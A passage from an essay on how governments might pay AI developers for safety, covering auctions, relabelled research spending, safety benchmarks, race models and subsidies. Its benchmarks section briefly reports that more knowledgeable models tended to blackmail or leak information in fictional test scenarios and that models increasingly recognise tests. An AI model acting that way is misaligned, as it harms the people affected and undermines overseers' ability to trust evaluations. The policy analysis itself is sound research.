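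The government can still look for signs of exaggeration. A developer might give the government a higher cost estimate than it gave its own board, or claim to fear a $90 million loss while risking billions on its next model. If the government finds such signs, it could pay only for costs that appear in documents written for other purposes.

Another remedy is to make developers compete for the money. In a reverse auction, sellers bid the lowest price they would accept. Suppose five small developers would install similar filters for $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $5 million and $8 million, and the government wants three filters. The three lowest bidders win, and each receives the lowest losing bid, $5 million. The developer that needs $3 million has no reason to bid higher, because doing so wouldn't raise its payment and could make it lose a profitable contract. This holds for risk-averse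 developers too, if the payment is certain.

The auction reveals the minimum payment each developer would accept, but it makes the government more likely to pay for filters that would have been installed anyway. A developer that already planned to install the filter would be willing to do so for no payment, so it would always be among the winners and would still collect $5 million. The government would need to exclude such developers before the bidding.

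An auction also needs more bidders than the government intends to pay. If there are three frontier developers and the government wants all of them to adopt a measure, there is no losing bid to set the price. If it pays only two, criminals may move to the third developer's model. Three companies that watch one another closely could also keep their bids high without discussing it.

With only one developer to persuade, the government could make a single offer and refuse to negotiate. Suppose the developer is equally likely to need $7.2 million or $18.9 million. An offer of $18.9 million is certain to succeed and leaves the public $11.1 million better off. An offer of $7.2 million leaves the public slightly better off on average, by $11.4 million, but half the time it fails and the developer releases the riskier version.

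A menu of contracts is another way to get information from a developer. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats regulation as a problem in which developers know things about themselves that the regulator doesn't. It draws on the revelation principle from economics. If some set of rules can achieve an outcome despite private information, so can a set under which people do best by reporting their information truthfully.

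In the invented example, the government could offer a choice between a flat $10.6 million and a guarantee that profit will be at least $78.8 million. The guarantee pays about $10.5 million on average, so a risk-neutral developer would take the flat payment. The developer with r(p) = p² values the guarantee at $18.9 million, so it would choose the guarantee. The government learns each developer's attitude to risk from its choice, and neither option costs more than $10.6 million on average. The flat payment is $3.4 million more than the risk-neutral developer needs, but much less than paying everyone $18.9 million.

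But to design this menu, the government has to know the developer's possible profits and how likely each one is. It would also struggle to use a menu repeatedly with the same few companies. A developer might choose the more expensive contract to protect its future payments if it expected the government to offer less next time to anyone who took the cheaper one.

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which the regulator doesn't ask about costs. Developers submit models for approval, and the regulator gives an extra reward to models that comply better than their rivals' models. This is an "all-pay" auction because every developer bears the cost of its safety work, whether or not it wins the reward. In the paper's tests, the scheme raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler rules.

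A contest like this suits risk-neutral developers best. A $14.4 million prize with an even chance of winning is worth $7.2 million to a risk-neutral developer but only $3.6 million to a risk-averse one with r(p) = p². The regulator also needs a reliable way to tell which model is safer.

### Relabelled work and Arbel's reply

Even real spending on safety may not prevent harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in 2024 after reportedly rushing its safety tests. An analysis after the launch found that the model did not meet the company's own standards on harmful persuasion. A research credit could have helped pay for the tests and the analysis without changing the release.

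A developer might also describe ordinary product development as safety research. The two overlap, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. The proposed credit covers "human-AI collaboration", for example, which could include a good deal of ordinary design work.

Arbel calls the difficulty of telling safety work from capability work the most serious objection to safety subsidies, but doubts that developers would exploit it. Arbel argues that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so it would be "economically irrational" to build elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, especially at the risk of a scandal.

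The reply is persuasive about diverting money but less so about relabelling, which requires no change to the research. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in capability than in safety. Suppose a developer spends $40 million on safety and $4 billion on capability. By relabelling 1% of its capability work as safety, it could double its reported safety spending and earn at least $10 million in credits, and its main expense would be the paperwork. If the penalty for being caught were repayment plus an equal fine, relabelling would be profitable on average whenever the chance of discovery was below 50%. Damage to the developer's reputation would lower that threshold.

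Tax records partly support Arbel. Britain's tax authority, HMRC (2026), estimates that error and fraud made up 5.3% of its spending on research tax reliefs in 2025–26. The rate was 11% in the schemes for small and medium-sized firms and 1.3% for large businesses. The large-business figure had been 0.8% until HMRC replaced an assumption with a review of 106 claims. These rates include honest mistakes. HMRC says a common error is claiming for spending that was not part of qualifying research.

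China gave large tax cuts to firms whose research spending passed a threshold, and some firms relabelled other expenses as research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that relabelled expenses made up 24.2% of the research spending that firms reported. The generous version of the American proposal would have a similar threshold, where one extra dollar of spending could earn a developer millions.

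British and Chinese officials had to decide whether spending was research at all. Officials running a safety credit would have to separate safety work from capability work, which is harder because both are real research, often done by the same people on the same computers. Arbel is probably right that a large developer wouldn't reorganise its research to win a credit, but it might well label more of its existing research as safety work. A sudden jump in reported safety spending without new staff or computing power would be a warning sign.

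One remedy is for experts to approve projects before the work begins. Appelt and colleagues found no significant drop in the use of research credits where countries required advance approval or registration, and more firms claimed them where an innovation agency helped run the scheme. These are correlations, but they suggest that closer checks need not drive firms away. Publishing the work would also help outsiders judge it, although developers could withhold details for security reasons. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) also proposes detailed safety records and industry benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models.

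### What safety benchmarks measure

Safety benchmarks may not measure safety well enough for a government to pay for better scores without examining a developer's accounts. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared results across dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. Some of these improvements may reduce harm, but the developer would have made them without a subsidy.

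Later work found that the problem goes beyond capability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently, perhaps because their designers defined it differently. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. Rankings by its accuracy score were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

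In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In one test, R-Judge, a model must decide whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models. Another test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent. Of the 18 models compared, a small one, Llama-3.1-8B, had the best AgentHarm score, but it correctly labelled only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge.

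The relationship between safety scores and capability also varied by measure. R-Judge's main score rose strongly with general knowledge, but models' success at recognising harmless records hardly did. In fictional scenarios that gave models a reason to blackmail someone or leak information, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. A regulator therefore couldn't adjust every safety score for capability by the same amount.

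Small samples make any correction less reliable. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless records and refusing harmful tasks with seven models, but it disappeared with 18 models. Many benchmark designers don't report this uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review that found only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

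Most safety tests are also unlike real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 68% of the benchmarks it reviewed used only a single exchange with the model, although many harms develop over longer conversations. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes good scores even harder to trust.

A payment based on test scores would need an outside body to run several tests, using questions the developer hasn't seen. Some of the tests would have to penalise false alarms. The payment should reward only improvement beyond what the model's general ability would predict. Even then, scores are better used to detect a bad product than to set the size of a payment.

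### Paying for results or for practices

A government could avoid benchmarks by paying for the result it wants, a year without an incident. In the invented example, a developer that releases now has a 98% chance of earning such a bonus, and one that chooses the safer version has a 99.5% chance. The difference is only 1.5 percentage points, so a risk-neutral developer would need a bonus of $7.2 million / 0.015 = $480 million to choose the safer version. The government would almost always have to pay it. A $480 million fine after an incident would have the same effect on the developer's choice at no cost to taxpayers.

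Payment for results is more realistic for common harms such as fraud, where a change could show up within months. But fraud may also fall because the police arrest a gang or criminals move to another company's model. The government would need a comparison group, such as similar customers who don't yet have the new filter.

Spending on safety is much easier to observe than safety itself. Narotzki describes a plan to tie tax incentives to "verifiable safety expenditures", such as staff training and tests against attacks. An accountant can confirm that a company paid for these, but not that they made its product safer. Subsidizing this spending makes most sense for early research, when nobody yet knows which measures work.

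For a known safety measure, it is better to pay for the practice itself. In the example, the developer would receive $7.2 million once an outside inspector had confirmed that it had done the three months of testing and installed the filter. The inspector would send both dangerous and harmless requests to the public version of the model, so that a filter would fail if it blocked everything or nothing.

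The checks should continue after launch, because a developer can change a filter in minutes. A fall in diverted requests, like Anthropic's in biology, could come from a more accurate filter or a looser one. The government could pay in instalments and repeat the tests before each payment. It should also review the list of approved practices often, since attackers learn to get around old filters and developers find cheaper ones. Paying for certification is a related option, though it can change how developers compete.

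## Paying developers who compete with one another

Smith's method calculates a payment for one clinician at a time. This is reasonable in a hospital, because a surgeon who agrees to operate doesn't change another surgeon's income or put that surgeon's patients at greater risk. But an AI developer that spends three more months on testing gives its rivals three months to win its customers. The rivals' response affects both the payment the developer needs and the total risk to the public.

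Suppose that the developer in the invented example has one rival, identical to it. If both adopt the safer version, neither can overtake the other during the testing, so each expects as much profit as if both had released now. A developer that releases now while its rival is still testing has the market to itself for a while and expects $94 million. The developer's expected profits, in millions of dollars, are:

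| Developer's choice | Rival releases now | Rival adopts the safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 88.2 | 94.0 |
| Safer version | 81.0 | 88.2 |

A developer earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. A risk-neutral developer must therefore be paid $7.2 million to adopt the safer version if its rival releases now, but only $5.8 million if its rival adopts it too.

Paying only one developer raises the other's profit by $5.8 million. Their combined profit falls by $1.4 million, and the public avoids $30 million of expected harm, so society gains $28.6 million before the cost of taxation. But if the rival hurried to exploit its lead and its chance of an incident rose from 2% to about 3.4%, the gain would disappear. If both developers adopted the safer version, the public would avoid $60 million of expected harm without reducing their combined profit.

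Some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race respond more to their rivals than to their own feelings about risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 online participants played companies racing in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize. The more often the winner had chosen unsafe development, the more likely they were to lose everything, with a maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90%.

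Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either, but their rival's last move did. Among participants who had just played safe and were level in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, unless their own last choice had been unsafe.

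Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after the data had failed to support their planned hypotheses, so the results need confirming. The participants were also volunteers playing a short game, and company boards may behave differently. Still, the experiment gives a designer another reason to doubt that paying for risk aversion would address the main cause of refusal.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every developer may not affect when they deploy. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each developer $10 billion, whoever deploys first. A developer then expects to lose $100 million whether it goes first or waits, so the loss doesn't affect its decision, and neither would a loss ten times as large. The argument is weaker if a developer's own care affects the chance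 of catastrophe. If extra testing cut that chance to 0.5%, the developer's expected loss would fall by $50 million.

### When cheaper computing lowers safety

Jensen, together with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, built a model of a race in which developers can affect the chance of disaster. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety. The results are:

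performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B describe how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β describe how quickly the results grow with more computing. The last parameter, θ (theta), measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. Safety is the odds against the developer causing a disaster, so a value of 99 means a 1% chance of one.

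A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The winner receives a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and each developer bears a cost d. In the main version, any developer can cause the disaster, whether or not it wins:

expected payoff = chance of no disaster × chance of winning − chance of disaster × d − cost of computing

Now suppose a developer doubles its computing and keeps the same split. The extra safety work multiplies its safety by 2^α, but the improved performance divides it by 2^(θβ). Safety falls overall if θβ is greater than α, which is the same as:

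θ > α/β

If α and β are both 0.5, for example, the critical value of θ is 1. Doubling the computing then raises a 1% chance of disaster to about 1.2% if θ is 1.5, but lowers it to about 0.8% if θ is 0.5.

When computing becomes cheaper, competing developers may change their split, because each also responds to the other. Jensen found that the condition still holds for identical developers. Cheaper computing lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. A general computing subsidy could therefore increase the risk of disaster, while a tax on computing could reduce it.

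It is hard to say which case applies to AI. θ could be low or even negative for self-driving cars, because customers are unlikely to buy one that performs well but isn't safe. Jensen also cites a study in which language models trained to be harmless improved with size at a similar rate to those trained to be helpful. Neither example shows how hard it would be to control a much more capable system. The model's equations were too complicated to solve in general, so Jensen tested its main results by computer for many combinations of parameters instead of proving them.

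### Choosing one developer to subsidise

A government could instead make computing cheaper for only one developer. In Jensen's model, a small subsidy often lowers safety, but a large enough one can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. A developer with a slight advantage still has to race, whereas one that nobody can catch can concentrate on safety. This result depends on developers caring about performance only as a way to win. A company that also wanted powerful AI for its own sake might keep racing even if no rival could catch it. A subsidy that large would also create something close to a monopoly.

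With a smaller subsidy, it matters which developer receives it. Jensen compared two developers, one of which was twice as productive at performance work, and halved the price of computing for one or both. When safety became moderately harder as performance improved, the best policy was to subsidise the more productive developer, because a bigger lead reduced the competitive pressure on it. When safety became much harder, the best policy was to subsidise neither. But when θ was low and either developer could cause a disaster, subsidising the less productive one was better, because it would have put less effort into safety if the gap had widened.

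Jensen warns about subsidising a developer that is only slightly more cautious than its rivals, where "cautious" means believing that safety is difficult to achieve. A simple calculation, separate from Jensen's, shows how such a subsidy can raise the risk. Suppose that two developers are equally likely to win and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The cautious one would cause a disaster 1% of the time if it won, and the other 2%, so the overall risk is 1.5%. A subsidy raises the cautious developer's chance of winning to 60%, but its rival responds by taking a fifth more risk, which raises the rival's 2% to 2.4%. The overall risk rises to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 2.4% = 1.56%.

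If the rival's risk were 20% instead of 2%, the same subsidy and the same response would lower the overall risk from 10.5% to 10.2%. Making a very reckless developer less likely to win reduces the overall risk by more than that developer's response increases it. A developer that thinks safety is trivially easy also has little safety spending left to cut.

Jensen found that even the advice to back a much more cautious developer holds reliably only if the winner alone can cause a disaster, because otherwise a reckless developer remains dangerous after it loses. The advice is also based on comparing help for one developer with help for the other, so it does not show that helping either is better than doing nothing.

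If caution means expecting greater losses from a disaster, subsidising the less cautious developer is often safer. Jensen explains in a blog post, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, that a less cautious developer tends to react to a disadvantage by cutting safety, while the same disadvantage does less damage when it falls on a cautious one. If the government has to charge one developer more for computing, Jensen recommends charging the cautious one more. In practice, this could discourage developers from appearing careful.

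### Paying for a level of safety instead of for inputs

These problems arise because a developer can use cheap computing for anything. In a later summary, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen considers three more targeted policies. A government could subsidise only safety research, subsidise all of a developer's spending if its plans meet a certified level of safety, or penalise developers whose plans fall short of that level. All three promote safety better than a general computing subsidy, but the conditional subsidy and the penalty can promote it significantly more than the research subsidy, and at lower cost.

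One likely reason is that a developer with cheaper safety research can move some of its own money into performance, while one that must reach a fixed level of safety has less freedom to do so. The certified subsidy also avoids the problem with choosing a favourite, since any developer can qualify, but only if it is safe enough after the subsidy has changed its plans. This advantage depends on a reliable certificate, which does not yet exist for AI.

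Developers might even welcome penalties. Jensen compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer a safer race but nobody wants to be the only one to slow down. In the invented example, a fine of slightly more than $7.2 million for releasing now would make the safer version the better choice whatever the rival did. Both developers would adopt it, earn the same $88.2 million as they would if both released now, and never pay the fine. Paying each of them $7.2 million would have the same effect on safety but cost taxpayers $14.4 million.

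ZEW's *Safe AI Made in the EU* (2024), a policy brief from a German economic research institute, proposes another way to pay for results, in which the European Union would announce fixed payments for technical milestones that make generative AI safer. If winners had to publish their methods, paying one developer would lower the cost of safety for every developer, so the payment would be less likely to intensify the race between them.

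### Rewards and punishments

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compared rewards for careful developers with punishments for careless ones. In their model, an unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy is earning the most. When the prize for winning is large, there are three possibilities:

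| Chance of disaster | What is best for developers as a group | What developers end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| p below 1 − 1/s | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| p between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s) | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| p above 1 − 1/(3s) | Safe development | Safe development |

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two boundaries are 33% and 78%, and incentives are needed only between them.

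The incentives come from other developers and change a developer's speed instead of its money. A safe developer can slow down an unsafe one, perhaps by reporting it to the authorities, or speed up another safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action slows the developer that takes it. Punishment usually reduced unsafe development more than rewards did, even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target. With s = 1.5, a punishment harsh enough to stop both developers could help safe behaviour spread whenever the chance of disaster was above 33%. A reward that added 1 to another developer's speed and took 0.5 from the giver's would only lower the upper boundary from 78% to 67%.

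However, very effective punishment also discouraged unsafe development when the chance of disaster was below 33%, which Han and colleagues consider over-regulation. Rewards did not have this side effect, so Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishments when the danger is clearly high.

This recommendation is less convincing when outsiders are harmed. The model includes only developers' gains and losses, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. In the invented example, a 2% chance of an incident is enough to make the safer version better for society, because other people bear $2 billion of harm. Including that harm shrinks the range in which punishment would be excessive. A government could also set a fine to match the expected damage, rather than only slow developers down.

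Penalties can still be too high if they stop developers from releasing products that benefit the public. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when a company should deploy a system that may turn out to be unsafe. For a single developer, they find that private and social incentives match if the ratio of uncompensated harm to the developer's liability equals the ratio of users' gains beyond the price to the developer's profit. If users gained $2 for every dollar of profit, the developer should pay for a third of the harm. With full liability, it might wait too long, because it would bear all of the harm but receive only a third of the benefit. In the invented example, users benefit equally from both versions, so this argument does not justify reducing the developer's liability when it chooses between them.

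### Subsidies that attract new developers

Jensen's model has a fixed set of developers, but over several years a subsidy can bring new ones into the industry. Environmental economists have studied this effect in pollution control. A tax on each tonne emitted and a subsidy for each tonne avoided can give a factory the same reason to cut its emissions, but the tax lowers the industry's profits while the subsidy raises them. Kohn explains in *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions* that subsidies are therefore efficient only in the short run. In the long run they attract too many firms, and total emissions can end up higher than with no subsidy.

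The same could happen with AI. Suppose that a new company must spend $80 million to enter the market and would then face the profits and risks of the original example, ignoring the effects of an identical rival. With a payment of $7.2 million for adopting the safer version, it would expect to earn $88.2 million and would enter. With a tax equal to the expected harm instead, it would expect to earn only 81 − 10 = $71 million from the safer version and would stay out. Unless its users gained at least $9 million beyond the price they paid, society would be better off without the company.

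A safety requirement for each developer does not limit total harm either. The US environmental regulator, the EPA (2024), notes in its guidelines for economic analysis that total pollution depends on the number of polluters even when each one has a fixed limit. In the example, three developers that release now cause $120 million of expected harm. If payments persuaded all three to adopt the safer version, the harm would fall to $30 million, but nine more developers with equally safe models would bring it back to $120 million. Nine new companies could plausibly enter a market for small AI applications, but very few could afford to build the most advanced models.

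Even one or two more developers at the frontier could matter because of their effect on the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when more companies share a fixed amount of resources, the industry devotes more of it to speed and less to safety. Once the number of companies passes a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from building AGI, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

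The effect of giving every company more resources also reverses at this critical number. In an account of the research, UChicago Harris (2026) reports that extra resources can make development safer when there are few competitors, because the companies have enough to work on both speed and safety. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A subsidy introduced before the limits could attract more competitors and make the limits harder to impose. The limits would also protect existing companies from competition, which could raise prices and give those companies more political influence.

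Competition can slow deployment as well as speed it up. Choi and colleagues show that a company may delay deployment to learn from a rival's experience, especially when tests before release reveal little and the two systems are likely to share the same faults. The companies then do less early deployment than would maximise their joint profit. But in their model, when a catastrophe would do society very great harm, it is usually best for nobody to deploy early. Their result is therefore a weak argument for using safety subsidies to attract new companies.

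### Subsidies that displace other safety work

Even if no new developer enters, a subsidy can reduce the safety work that other companies do. This is especially likely when one company provides an AI model and others build products with it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models competing firms that buy access to one provider's AI, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. Both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training. The firms do so because bad advice from a chatbot could damage their reputation or lead to a fine.

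Each firm has a total level of safety at which more training would cost it more than the accidents it prevents. The firm makes up whatever the provider has left undone:

firm's own effort = total safety it wants − provider's contribution, or zero if the provider already supplies enough

Suppose each firm wants a total of 100. If the provider's contribution rises from 50 to 80, each firm cuts its own effort from 50 to 20, and the total stays at 100. Until the firms' own effort reaches zero, a subsidy to the provider therefore saves them money but adds nothing to safety.

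Reaching that point could be expensive, because the provider's general training data is less relevant to each firm's product than the firm's own data. If the provider's contribution equals the square root of the number of examples it uses, it needs 2,500 examples to contribute 50, 6,400 to contribute 80 and 10,000 to contribute 100.

While the firms still do some of the work, subsidizing them works better than subsidizing the provider, because it raises the total they want. In one version of the model, halving the firms' training costs raises that total from 100 to about 141. Once the provider does all the work, the subsidy should go to the provider.

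Tsoy finds a similar difference for regulation. Requiring total safety of 120 in the firms' finished products would raise it to that level, but requiring the provider to contribute 80 would leave the total at 100. Larger fines for accidents would also make the firms want more safety. These policies need no subsidy, but they reduce profits, and strict ones could lead firms to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market.

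Competition among firms usually increases safety spending in Tsoy's model, but often makes developers cut corners in Jensen's. The results differ because Tsoy's firms pay for their accidents, so a safer product lowers their costs and helps them win sales. Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risk. A travel agency has a reason to stop its chatbot from giving bad legal advice, but little reason to prevent the underlying model from helping someone attack strangers. If the firms were doing nothing about that danger, they would have no work to cut in response to a subsidy to the provider, so even a small subsidy could increase safety.

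### Whether to pay one developer, all of them or none

A government should pay no one if it can make developers bear the cost of the harm through liability, a tax or a fine. It should also avoid paying when the subsidy would make computing cheaper for any purpose, replace work that other firms would have done, or attract enough new developers to cancel the benefit. When a payment still looks useful, the test is whether:

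harm avoided by the developers it pays − harm added by rivals and new entrants > change in all developers' costs and profits + cost of raising the money

The government should pay all the main developers when each one refuses mainly because it would fall behind, or when criminals could switch to an unprotected model. The payments should not depend on everyone taking part, since each developer might then wait for the others. In the example with two rivals, the government could promise each developer slightly more than $7.2 million if it adopts the safer version alone and slightly more than $5.8 million if both do. Each would then be better off adopting whatever the other did, so both would adopt, at a total cost of about $11.6 million. If an important rival is abroad and will not take part, the government has to include that rival's likely response in the test.

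Paying one developer makes sense when its rivals have little reason to respond. This could be the case when the payment is for better protection against theft of its model, which need not delay a launch or annoy customers, or when only that developer has a model capable of the harm the payment is meant to prevent. A developer's being slightly more cautious than its rivals is not a good enough reason to pay only that developer.
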